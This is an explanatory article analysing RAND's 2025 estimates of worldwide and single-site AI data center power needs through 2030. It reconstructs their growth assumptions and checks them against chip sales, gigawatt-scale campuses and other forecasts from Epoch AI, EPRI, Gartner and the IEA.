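# RAND's estimates of AI power requirements under exponential growth

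## What the RAND report estimated and what its figures measure

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* is a January 2025 report by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim, published by RAND, an American nonprofit that does research for policymakers. The authors estimate how much electric power the world's AI data centers would need by 2030 if recent growth continued. They then consider how American competitiveness would be affected if the United States could not supply its share of that power.

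Data centers are buildings where companies run thousands of computers, along with the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Much of this computing is for websites, banking, email, video and file storage rather than AI. AI models run on specialized processors, called AI chips, which do the necessary arithmetic quickly but use a lot of power. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, can draw 700 watts, compared with 300 watts for the V100 two generations earlier. Developers of large models install tens of thousands of such chips.

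Two of the RAND report's three authors, Pilz and Heim (2023), had earlier reported in *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry, that hubs such as Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia already lacked the power for new projects. Two months after the RAND report, its three authors and two others published *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025), which listed the policy steps they thought most urgent for a planned federal strategy on AI.

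### The headline figures

The RAND report gives its estimates in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor or the demand of a city of a million people.

| What the figure covers | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New AI data center capacity, worldwide | during 2025 | 10 GW |
| All AI data center capacity, worldwide | 2027 | 68 GW |
| All AI data center capacity, worldwide | 2030 | 327 GW |
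| One training run in a single location | 2028 | up to 1 GW |
| One training run in a single location | 2030 | up to 8 GW |

The RAND report compares its estimates with existing power capacity. The 10 GW for 2025 is more than Utah's total power capacity. California's total in 2022 was 86 GW, according to the abstract and key findings in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, and all the world's data centers, AI or not, had a capacity of 88 GW that year. The 2030 estimate for AI alone is 3.7 times that global data center capacity.

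The first row of the table shows added capacity, and the next two show totals. The "10 gigawatts by 2025" in TweakTown's headline could be mistaken for a total. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the RAND report for a 2025 total of about 21 GW, twice the capacity of Utah. Subtracting the 10 GW of new capacity leaves about 11 GW at the end of 2024, so the estimate had the world's AI capacity nearly doubling in one year.

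RAND's newsletter also caused confusion by describing the 2027 figure as "almost a doubling" of data centers' 2022 power requirements. The 2027 figure is 68 GW and the 2022 figure is 88 GW, so the phrase makes sense only if the 68 GW is added to the 88 GW. The total would then be 156 GW, or 1.77 times the 2022 level.

That sum is rough. It double-counts any AI capacity already included in the 88 GW, though this error is probably small, since ITU cites an estimate of 4.3 GW for AI data centers in 2023. (ITU places that figure in the United States but then compares the 2025 total with it, so its geographical scope is unclear.) The sum also holds the power capacity of all other data centers at its 2022 level. There is some precedent for this, since Pilz and Heim found in 2023 that efficiency gains had kept the industry's power consumption roughly constant for five years while the industry grew.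 Neither point matters much for 2030, because the AI figure is much larger than the baseline.

### What the estimates depend on

All the longer-range figures are conditional. The world totals for 2027 and 2030 hold if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, by about the same factor every year. The figures for a single training run hold if training compute, the total number of calculations used to produce a model, also keeps growing as it has. The abstract states both conditions, but the list of key findings has only "could reach" for the world totals, so a reader who sees 327 GW there or in a news story may well mistake it for a forecast of what companies will build.

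The 327 GW figure estimates how much power AI data centers would need, not how much capacity will be in operation. The RAND report warns that the United States might fail to provide the power, in which case some AI data centers would be built in other countries or not at all. An estimate of need is useful for that argument because it can exceed what utilities deliver, and the difference is the shortage. A prediction of capacity in operation would not show a shortage, at least for the world as a whole.

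The condition about chips depends partly on power, since a company that cannot plug in its chips has little reason to order more. A severe electricity shortage would therefore slow the growth in chip supply from which RAND derived the need for electricity. The estimate covers the case in which power does not limit chip purchases.

In 2023, Pilz and Heim thought global data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even with explosive demand for AI, because of supply chain constraints and the lack of spare power on the grid. They called that part of their survey speculative. Adding the RAND figures to an unchanged 88 GW gives 156 GW in 2027 and 415 GW in 2030, which implies average growth of 12 percent a year to 2027 and 39 percent a year from 2027 to 2030. To reach the 2030 figure, the whole industry would have to grow for three years at about the fastest pace that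 Pilz and Heim, who also co-wrote the RAND report, had considered likely eighteen months earlier.

### Power and energy, capacity and use

Power is a rate, like the speed of a car, and energy is the amount that accumulates over time, like the distance the car covers. Watts, megawatts (MW, one million watts) and gigawatts measure power. Watt-hours measure energy, and at the scale of countries the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), one trillion watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of 1 GW that never lets up uses 8.76 TWh in a year. To turn a year's energy into average power, one divides:

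average power in GW = energy in TWh ÷ 8.76

The RAND estimates are all in units of power, while many other studies of data centers use energy. For instance, RANE's *In the U.S., the AI Revolution Could Create Localized Power Crunches* (2024) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centers worldwide used 460 TWh in 2022. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of 52.5 GW.

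The RAND report's 88 GW and the IEA's 52.5 GW both describe the world's data centers in 2022. They differ because the RAND figure is power capacity, the most that the facilities can draw at one moment, while the IEA figure is average use. Average use is lower because computers seldom all work at full load and operators keep some capacity in reserve for failures. The ratio of average use to capacity, called utilization, is about 60 percent here.

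Pilz and Heim's 2023 survey gives a second estimate of average use, about 45 GW, which they explicitly distinguish from the maximum load. Dividing it by the 88 GW of capacity implies a utilization of 51 percent. The comparison is loose because the 45 GW comes from electricity consumption figures, some of them from 2021, while the 88 GW comes from a separate estimate of capacity. About a third of the 45 GW also went to cryptocurrency mining. If the 88 GW excludes mining sites, the comparable average is closer to 30 GW and the utilization closer to a third. In a calculation of their own, Pilz and Heim assumed 50 percent utilization for large data centers.

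Comparing RAND's 327 GW with a forecast in terawatt-hours requires assuming a utilization rate. That capacity would consume about 2,860 TWh a year if it were used around the clock, but about 1,430 TWh at half utilization. AI data centers may well run closer to their limit than older ones because their chips are too expensive to leave idle, but the 2022 baseline doesn't show how much closer.

Capacity is still the natural measure for the RAND report's question, because a utility has to size its lines, transformers and power plants for the largest load a customer may place on them, regardless of the yearly average. Energy matters more for the electricity bill and for emissions.

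Power plants also produce less on average than their capacity, which affects the comparison with California. The state's 86 GW is the most its plants can produce at once. Nuclear reactors run near their maximum most of the time, whereas the output of wind and solar farms depends on the weather. Pilz and Heim assumed that renewable plants average 33 percent of their capacity, so the 6,400 MW that Meta had reported adding to the grid would yield about 2,100 MW on average. At that rate, a data center with a constant load of 1 GW uses as much energy in a year as 3 GW of wind and solar capacity can supply. The 68 GW estimated for 2027 is about four-fifths of California's capacity, but in steady use it would take up a larger share of what the state's plants actually generate.

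A one-gigawatt data center also has less than a gigawatt available for AI chips. In Nvidia's standard 2023 server, eight H100 chips accounted for 5.6 of the 10.2 kilowatts, with the rest going to other processors, memory, networking and fans. According to Pilz and Heim, cooling the building takes another 10 to 30 percent of the facility's electricity.

### One training run and the world total

AI data centers are used for training and inference. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and it typically uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. The world totals in the RAND report include both, while the figures of 1 GW and 8 GW are each for a single training run.

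The world total of 327 GW already includes the chips used for that training run, so the run's 8 GW is 2.4 percent of the total. ITU likewise describes training runs as a small share of AI's energy use and inference as the larger share.

The RAND report singles out training because a large training run may need its power at one point on the grid. The chips in a run constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast connections, so developers have preferred to keep them together. Inference consists of many small, separate jobs, which a company can spread over data centers in different regions.

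Even 1 GW is a lot of power for one site by industry standards. A typical new data center in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 MW, and Pilz and Heim estimated that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 MW. AI sites then grew quickly. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI systems, each on a single campus. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. RAND's estimate for a training run in 2028 is a little over three times as much, and its estimate for 2030 is 27 times as much.

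Pilz and colleagues also extended their own trend, in which the power needs of the leading systems had doubled about every year, to estimate that the largest system would need 9 GW in June 2030. This is close to RAND's 8 GW but gives that figure only limited support. Pilz and Heim worked on both studies, and training runs and AI supercomputers have grown together, so a slowdown in one would probably appear in the other. The estimates also measure slightly different things, since the 9 GW is for a whole installation and the 8 GW is for a single computation, which need not use every chip on a site. *Power demands of frontier AI training*, by the research institute Epoch AI, put the largest training runs of its time at just over 100 MW, well below the capacity of Colossus.

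The words "up to" in the training estimates leave room for decentralized training, which the report's key findings mention. In decentralized training, a developer splits one run across data centers in several places. The run would still need about the same total power, but no single site would have to supply all of it. Four linked 2 GW campuses could in principle do the work of one 8 GW campus, if the connections between them were fast enough.

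A run of this size, drawing a constant 8 GW for 90 days, would use about 17 TWh, roughly 1 percent of what 327 GW of AI data centers would consume in a year at half utilization. The grid connection would be the difficult part because a utility would have to deliver the output of eight reactors to one customer at a single site.

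## How the two trend extrapolations work

RAND estimates the world's total AI power demand separately from the power needed for a single training run. The world total grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year between 2027 and 2030, while the power needed for the largest training run grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year between 2028 and 2030.

### From chip supply to total power

The world total is the product of three quantities:

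power capacity = AI chips in use × rated chip power × overhead multiplier

The overhead multiplier adds the power for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives the example of xAI's Colossus. Colossus had a peak capacity of 150 MW for its first 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 watts per chip, which is 2.1 times the H100's rated 700 watts. At that rate, a million H100s would need 1.5 GW.

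To project the total power requirement, one adds the power needed by the chips that companies install each year and subtracts that of the chips they retire. According to EPRI, RAND put the total at 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025 and used a growth rate of 70 percent a year. The rate comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that annual chip production could grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, with a middle case of 70 percent.

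The result depends heavily on whether the 70 percent applies to the chips made each year or to all the chips in use. The table shows both versions, starting from 10.7 GW and ignoring retirement. In the version where annual additions grow, they grow from RAND's 10 GW of new capacity in 2025.

| End of year | New capacity, growing 70% a year | Total with those additions | Total if the whole stock grows 70% a year | RAND estimate |
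|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 GW | 21 GW | 18 GW | |
| 2026 | 17 GW | 38 GW | 31 GW | |
| 2027 | 29 GW | 67 GW | 53 GW | 68 GW |
| 2028 | 49 GW | 116 GW | 89 GW | |
| 2029 | 84 GW | 199 GW | 152 GW | |
| 2030 | 142 GW | 341 GW | 258 GW | 327 GW |

Letting the additions grow gives a total within 2 percent of RAND's for 2027 and about 4 percent above it for 2030. Retiring the original 10.7 GW of chips, which would be at least six years old by the end of 2030, lowers the 2030 total to 330 GW. This calculation is a reconstruction, but the fit at both dates suggests that RAND's totals are for the end of the year and that the 70 percent refers to production.

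EPRI attributes the same 70 percent growth rate to RAND but arrives at only 140 GW worldwide in 2030. Its figure is lower because it applied the rate to a stock of 10 GW for five years, whereas the reconstruction compounds the yearly additions and includes a sixth year. About two-fifths of the reconstruction's 2030 total would be capacity added during 2030 itself, so if the build-out ran one year late, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 200 GW.

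The growth rate matters even more. The same calculation gives 138 GW in 2030 if additions grow by 30 percent a year, the low end of Sevilla and colleagues' range, and 641 GW if they grow by 100 percent. Rising power per chip, which the reconstruction does not account for, could also push the total up. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has a rated power of 1,000 watts. If the number of new chips grew by 70 percent a year and their rated power rose by 43 percent every two years, new capacity would roughly double each year.

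RAND's published totals of 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030 imply growth by a factor of 1.69 a year, or a doubling every 16 months. If the yearly factor after 2027 were 1.4, the 2030 total would be 187 GW, and if it were 2, the total would be 544 GW. Near RAND's rate, changing the yearly factor by 0.1 moves the 2030 total by about 60 GW, almost as much as the whole estimate for 2027.

### From training compute to power at one site

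A training run needs a certain number of calculations, and its hardware performs a certain number of them for each unit of energy. Dividing one by the other gives the energy for the run, and dividing that energy by the length of the run gives the power:

power = training compute ÷ (energy efficiency × length of the run)

xAI's Grok 3 shows how this works. EPRI puts its training compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ calculations, on hardware with a peak capacity of 150 MW, over perhaps 120 days. Running at 150 MW for that long would use 0.43 TWh, so the data center performed about 260 billion calculations per joule (one watt for one second). A run with twice the compute on the same type of chip would need 300 MW to finish in 120 days, or 150 MW if xAI let it run for 240 days.

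The same relation holds for growth rates. In EPRI's example, training compute grows by 4 times a year, energy efficiency by 1.4 times and the length of runs by 1.26 times:

growth in power = 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27 times a year

RAND's estimates rise from 1 GW in 2028 to 8 GW in 2030, which is growth of 2.83 times a year, or a doubling every eight months. EPRI's example would give almost exactly the same rate if runs stopped getting longer (4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.86). But the match could easily be a coincidence, because RAND's figures are so round. If "1 GW" covers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 GW and "8 GW" anything from 7.5 to 8.5 GW, the implied growth lies between 2.2 and 4.1 times a year. That range is too wide to infer what RAND assumed about efficiency or the length of runs.

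The world total is based on the number of chips and their rated power, so energy efficiency does not directly affect it. The B200 performs about 62 percent more calculations per watt than the H100, but each B200 adds more to the total because it draws more power. Better efficiency would lower the total only if companies responded by buying fewer chips or chips with lower rated power.

### Two related extrapolations

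Pilz and colleagues estimated the power of the largest systems more directly. They searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, with separate searches for each country. A language model pulled system names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers then checked each candidate by hand. They included a system only if it had at least 1 percent of the computing performance of the world's leading system when it started operating.

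The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies often keep their systems secret. The growth trend is based on only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they entered service. Where owners had not reported a system's power, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of chips, plus overhead. The low coverage could distort the trend if companies became more or less willing to announce their largest systems over time.

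Pilz and colleagues found that the power requirements of the leading systems doubled about every 13 months. Starting from Colossus at 300 MW in March 2025, they projected 600 MW in June 2026, 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in 2028, 5 GW in 2029 and 9 GW in June 2030. Shortening the doubling time by just one month would raise the June 2030 figure from 8.6 GW (unrounded) to 11.4 GW. Their 90 percent confidence interval for yearly growth is 1.6 to 2.2 times, which would put the June 2030 figure between 3.5 GW and 19 GW.

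The leading site has so far grown faster than this path. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, seven months before this path reaches one gigawatt. That figure covers only the computing equipment, so the whole facility needs more power. Training runs do not necessarily use a site's full capacity. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing performance that the largest known training runs required, according to Pilz and colleagues.

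EPRI forecast the power used by the largest individual training runs. That power had grown by 2.2 times a year since 2018, and the white paper projects growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year through 2030. The projection assumes that each year training compute grows by 4.2 times, efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent, and runs lengthen by 10 to 20 percent. A simulation sampled thousands of combinations of these rates, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and the median result was growth of 2.6 times a year.

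The fitted trend was at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives 4 GW at 2.2 times a year and 16 GW at 2.9 times a year, which is the forecast range for the largest run in 2030. RAND's 8 GW is well within that range, and its 1 GW for 2028 is at the lower end of EPRI's 1 to 2 GW. The Grok 3 run had already used 150 MW, so starting from it instead of the trend line would nearly double both ends of the 2030 range.

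The three estimates of 8 GW, 9 GW and 4 to 16 GW come from overlapping teams and data. The RAND report and the supercomputer study share two authors, and the study's other two authors work at Epoch AI, which prepared the EPRI white paper. The white paper uses the supercomputer dataset to corroborate its trend, while Pilz and colleagues rely on Epoch AI's records of chips and AI models. If those records overstated how fast the largest training runs were growing, several of the estimates could be too high for the same reason. The agreement between the estimates is still a useful check on the arithmetic, because Pilz and colleagues started from installed hardware and EPRI from training compute, but it adds little to the case that the growth will continue.

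### What the fitted trends leave out

An exponential fit summarizes how fast something grew in the past. The confidence interval around the growth rate reflects the scatter in the data, not whether the causes of growth will last. Past growth was also less steady than a yearly rate implies. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the leading system needed 13 MW in June 2019 and only 40 MW in June 2024, but Colossus reached 300 MW nine months later.

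RAND's two extrapolations cannot both continue for long. Power demand from the largest training run grows faster than the world total for AI, so its share rises from 2.4 percent in 2030 to 100 percent in about 2037. At least one of the trends has to change before then, and cost may well be the reason. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a 9 GW system would cost about $200 billion and the facility another $90 billion. EPRI expects fourfold annual growth in compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", though it found little evidence of a slowdown in 2025.

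Efficiency gains are the steadier part of the single-run calculation. EPRI cites improvements of 26 percent a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40 percent a year for nine widely used AI chips since 2019. It averages the two for its baseline of 33 percent. The higher assumption of 52 percent adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do up to twice as many calculations for the same energy. Over five years, hardware becomes 4.2 times as efficient at 33 percent a year and 8.1 times at 52 percent, so the higher assumption roughly halves the power estimate for 2030.

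More recent data support a rate within this range. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest data center's power, or a factor of 2.3 a year. Together, these rates imply that efficiency at the largest sites improved by about 43 percent a year.

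The assumption about the length of training runs is weaker. Runs for the largest models had been getting 40 to 50 percent longer each year, and many now last about 100 days. Pilz and colleagues calculate that at 40 percent a year, the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier put the sensible maximum at 14 to 15 months, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can finish at the same time with a better model. Competition pushes developers toward much shorter runs than that.

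If training runs stop getting longer, developers can either build larger sites to keep compute on trend, which makes power grow faster, or accept slower growth in compute. EPRI acknowledges this problem with its formula, which treats the three growth rates as independent. Efficiency adds a similar problem, because a developer may use a better chip to train a larger model instead of saving power. The historical trend of 2.2 times a year seems a safer central estimate than 2.6 or 2.8 because it requires no assumption about how the three rates interact.

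### Splitting a training run across sites

In the simplest method of decentralized training, called data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model. Each site processes its own share of a batch of training data and calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change. The sites then exchange and combine these results, apply the same update to every copy, and start on the next batch.

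Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would link them. The model has 72 trillion parameters and needs 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. To delay the run by no more than five days, the sites must exchange data for each update in about a quarter of a second.

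Signals would take only 24 milliseconds to travel around the network. Most of the time in each exchange would go to transmitting the data, whose volume requires links with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. With such links, an exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost roughly $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per batch, extrapolating from research on smaller training runs, whereas the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with at most 63 million. With batches of 63 million tokens, the sites would have to update the model about every 0.27 seconds, and data exchanges of 0.22 seconds could add about 80 percent to the training time. Faster links, or exchanging data while the chips keep computing, would reduce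 the delay. Results at smaller scale are encouraging. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Companies still have reasons to prefer a single campus. A long-distance network adds points of failure, building in several states requires several sets of permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI expects developers to secure the largest sites they can and to split training runs when they have no alternative. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes dividing a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about 1 GW. If developers did the same with RAND's run for 2030, they would need eight sites the size of today's largest.

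How much this helps depends on the distance between the sites. Google has reportedly built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. Campuses this close together don't put the whole load on one grid connection, but they may still depend on the same regional power plants and transmission lines.

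## What chip counts, data center records and other forecasts show

Nearly two years of AI chip purchases since the RAND report came out in January 2025 provide a check on its estimate of worldwide AI power demand. The largest data center campuses now running provide a rougher check on its single-site figures.

### The chips sold by the end of 2025

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it would take about 30 GW to run every AI chip that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold by the end of 2025. The researchers used company financial reports to estimate how many chips of each type the makers sold each quarter, then multiplied those numbers by each chip's rated power and by 2.5 to account for overhead. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100 and H200 chips in the last quarter of 2024. At 700 watts each, these chips can draw 0.48 GW, or 1.2 GW with overhead.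 Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 580,000 to 797,000 chips gives 1.0 to 1.4 GW.

The overhead multiplier is less certain than the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI derived its multiplier of 2.5 from a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 servers, but many of the chips sold since 2022 are in other servers. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center's power is "roughly twice" that of its chips, and the ratio for xAI's Colossus was 2.1. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford report, gives the unrounded total as 29.6 GW, of which the chips account for 11.8 GW. With a multiplier of 2.0, the total falls to 24 GW.

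Both figures are upper limits on actual use because they assume that every chip runs at its rated power at once. Business Today mistakenly describes the 29.6 GW as power that data centers "were using". The count also includes chips that makers had delivered but customers had not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their computing power relative to an H100) had been sold by the end of 2025, and that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter. Reducing the power estimates by the same proportion, one fifth, gives 19 to 24 GW. This is probably a little low, because the newest chips do more computing per watt, so the uninstalled chips account for less than a fifth of the power.

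RAND's total for the end of 2025 was about 21 GW, according to ITU. Working back from RAND's 68 GW for 2027, with growth of 1.69 times a year, gives 24 GW. So RAND's estimate is close to the capacity that was probably running, and below what all the chips sold would need.

Epoch AI's quarterly records can also be used to check the growth rate. The chips sold in 2023 had a combined rated power of about 1 GW, and those sold in 2024 had nearly 4 GW. The total by the end of 2024 was a little over 5 GW, which is close to RAND's starting value of 10.7 GW when multiplied by an overhead of 2.0. Chips sold in 2025 added 6 to 7 GW, 70 to 80 percent more than those sold in 2024. RAND's 70 percent growth rate for production was therefore about right for the first year, but its estimate of 10 GW of new capacity in 2025 was low. The chips sold that year would need about 13 GW at an overhead of 2.0 and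 over 16 GW at 2.5.

| Overhead multiplier | Total at end of 2025 | Target | Yearly growth needed in the total | Yearly growth needed in new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 24 GW | 68 GW in 2027 | 69% | about 40% |
| 2.5 | 30 GW | 68 GW in 2027 | 52% | about 10% |
| 2.0 | 24 GW | 327 GW in 2030 | 69% | about 56% |
| 2.5 | 30 GW | 327 GW in 2030 | 62% | about 46% |

The last column shows how much faster companies would have to add capacity each year, starting from what they added in 2025. Chip supply looks easily sufficient to meet the 68 GW estimate. At the higher overhead, chip sales would barely have to grow.

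Epoch AI has not published an equally exact total for 2026. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says only that AI was using "tens of gigawatts" by mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of newly sold chips had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year over that period, the power needed for new chips grew by about 1.8 times a year. At that rate, the world total would be between 47 and 59 GW at the end of 2026, compared with 40 GW on the path worked back from RAND's 2027 estimate. It would pass 68 GW during 2027.

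To reach the 2030 estimate, companies would have to increase the capacity they add by about half every year for five years, adding 110 to 120 GW in 2030 alone. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, the additions in 2030 would cost $4.5 to $5 trillion. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together are projected to spend a little over $800 billion on capital investments in 2026, already more than their operating cash flow. Chips may get cheaper per gigawatt by 2030, but companies will also have to replace many of the chips they are installing now.

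### Campuses of a gigawatt

RAND estimated that a single training run could need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028. Campuses of that size are already operating. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the power of the computing equipment at 1,037 MW for the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, 946 MW for xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. To estimate the power of the whole facility, including cooling, Epoch AI normally multiplies by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for others. By that method, all three campuses would exceed 1 GW, with Colossus 2 at about 1.3 GW and New Carlisle at about 1.2 GW.

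These estimates are uncertain because owners rarely disclose how much power a site uses. Epoch AI often infers it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's equipment could therefore plausibly need between 740 and 1,450 MW.

Owners plan to make several sites much larger. New Carlisle is due to reach 1,925 MW of computing equipment in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion, but plans still change. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the developer of the Goodnight site in Texas cut its plans from seven buildings to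 as few as three or four.

Even if all the plans go ahead, they fall short of the recent trend of doubling every ten months. Extending that trend from New Carlisle's current size gives about 3.6 GW in the spring of 2028, when Fairwater is due to reach 2.3 GW. The shortfall may just mean that the site that will be largest by then is not yet under construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes how developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in less than two years. To host an 8 GW training run at the end of 2030, the size of the largest site would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year after Fairwater is finished. That is slower than the recent trend, but nobody has begun building a campus close to 8 GW.

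The campuses show that developers can bring a gigawatt to one location, but not that anyone has used a gigawatt for one training run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Even a developer with a campus to itself would also use it for experiments and serving customers. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use for research and development.

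Epoch AI's guide to AI data centers estimated the size of future training runs from Grok 4, which xAI trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. If that number grew fivefold each year, the largest run after two years would need 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about half of Fairwater. The guide expected Fairwater to need 3.3 GW in total, so the run would draw around 1.6 GW, or less if it lasted longer than Grok 4's. By this estimate, RAND's 1 GW for 2028 looks reasonable and possibly low. RAND's 8 GW for 2030 remains an extrapolation, as does Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW.

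Site records are less useful for checking the world total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so sites Epoch AI tracked in July 2026 accounted for about 27 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which accounted for an estimated 44 percent. The rest is at sites it does not track, many of them smaller data centers that are hard to find.

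### Forecasts that start from energy or construction

Most other forecasts for 2030 are well below RAND's, but they often measure something else. Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts that data centers of all kinds will use over 1,200 TWh in 2030, an average of 137 GW. RAND's 327 GW of capacity is for AI alone and would use about 2,860 TWh at full load.

Gartner's total includes non-AI data centers, which have to be subtracted before comparing it with RAND's figure. If they still use the 460 TWh that the IEA estimated for all data centers in 2022, when AI was a small part of the industry, 740 TWh is left for AI, or 84 GW on average. That is 243 GW less than RAND's figure. At 60 percent utilization, RAND's data centers would draw 196 GW on average, so utilization accounts for 131 GW of the gap, slightly more than half. The other 112 GW comes from different forecasts of how much AI capacity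 companies will build.

Utilization explains less of the gap if AI data centers run closer to capacity. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* compares data centers to factories and refineries, whose owners try to get the most out of expensive equipment. At 80 percent utilization, it would explain only about a quarter of the gap. To explain the whole gap, the world's AI data centers would have to run at 26 percent of capacity, which seems unlikely because companies would have little reason to buy so many chips and use them so little.

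The International Energy Agency's latest forecast also implies much slower growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency expects $4 trillion of spending to double demand by 2030, adding about as much as Great Britain uses. The doubling more likely applies to all data centers than to AI data centers, as the headline has it, because the power needed for AI chips more than doubled in 2025. Great Britain's electricity generation averages roughly 33 GW, equivalent to 55 GW of capacity at 60 percent utilization. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, $4 trillion would pay for nearly 100 GW. Adding these amounts to the 30 GW at the end of 2025 gives a range of 85 to 130 GW in 2030. The same article mentions 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW, an average of 540 MW each.

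Ostrovsky writes that AI data centers in the United States could need 100 GW by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers there will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. One can use the American share of AI chips to convert these figures to a world total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

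| Forecast | Published figure | Rough equivalent in AI capacity worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 327 GW of AI capacity in 2030 | 327 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 183 GW in the US by 2032 | 250 GW, in 2032 |
| Gartner | 1,200 TWh for all data centers in 2030 | 140 GW |
| Ostrovsky | 100 GW for AI in the US by 2030 | 140 GW |
| IEA, as reported by Morales | demand doubling by 2030 | 85 to 130 GW |

The conversions are rough. Gartner's 140 GW would be 106 GW at 80 percent utilization, for instance, so its agreement with Ostrovsky's figure is partly coincidence. But all the forecasts for 2030 are less than half of RAND's.

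Some of the disagreement is about how much power AI needs today. S&P Global reported in August 2025 that EPRI and Epoch AI put current AI demand at 5 GW and expected it to exceed 50 GW by 2030. Epoch AI's guide to data centers put American AI use at about 5 GW and the need in late 2027 at 20 to 30 GW. But if 72 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 are in the United States, they would need 17 to 21 GW, which is most of the late 2027 estimate two years early. Idle and uninstalled chips explain part of the difference from the 5 GW estimate, but probably not a factor of three or four.

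The 2030 figures depend heavily on the baseline. EPRI forecasts roughly a tenfold increase in five years. The same increase from the chip count's 24 to 30 GW would give 240 to 300 GW worldwide, not far below RAND's estimate. Forecasters who start from 5 GW can therefore expect very fast growth and still reach a modest total. Later estimates have tended to be higher. Ostrovsky's estimate of 100 GW for 2030, published by Epoch AI in July 2026, is about twice what Epoch AI and EPRI had forecast for the United States eleven months earlier.

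### The case for scepticism

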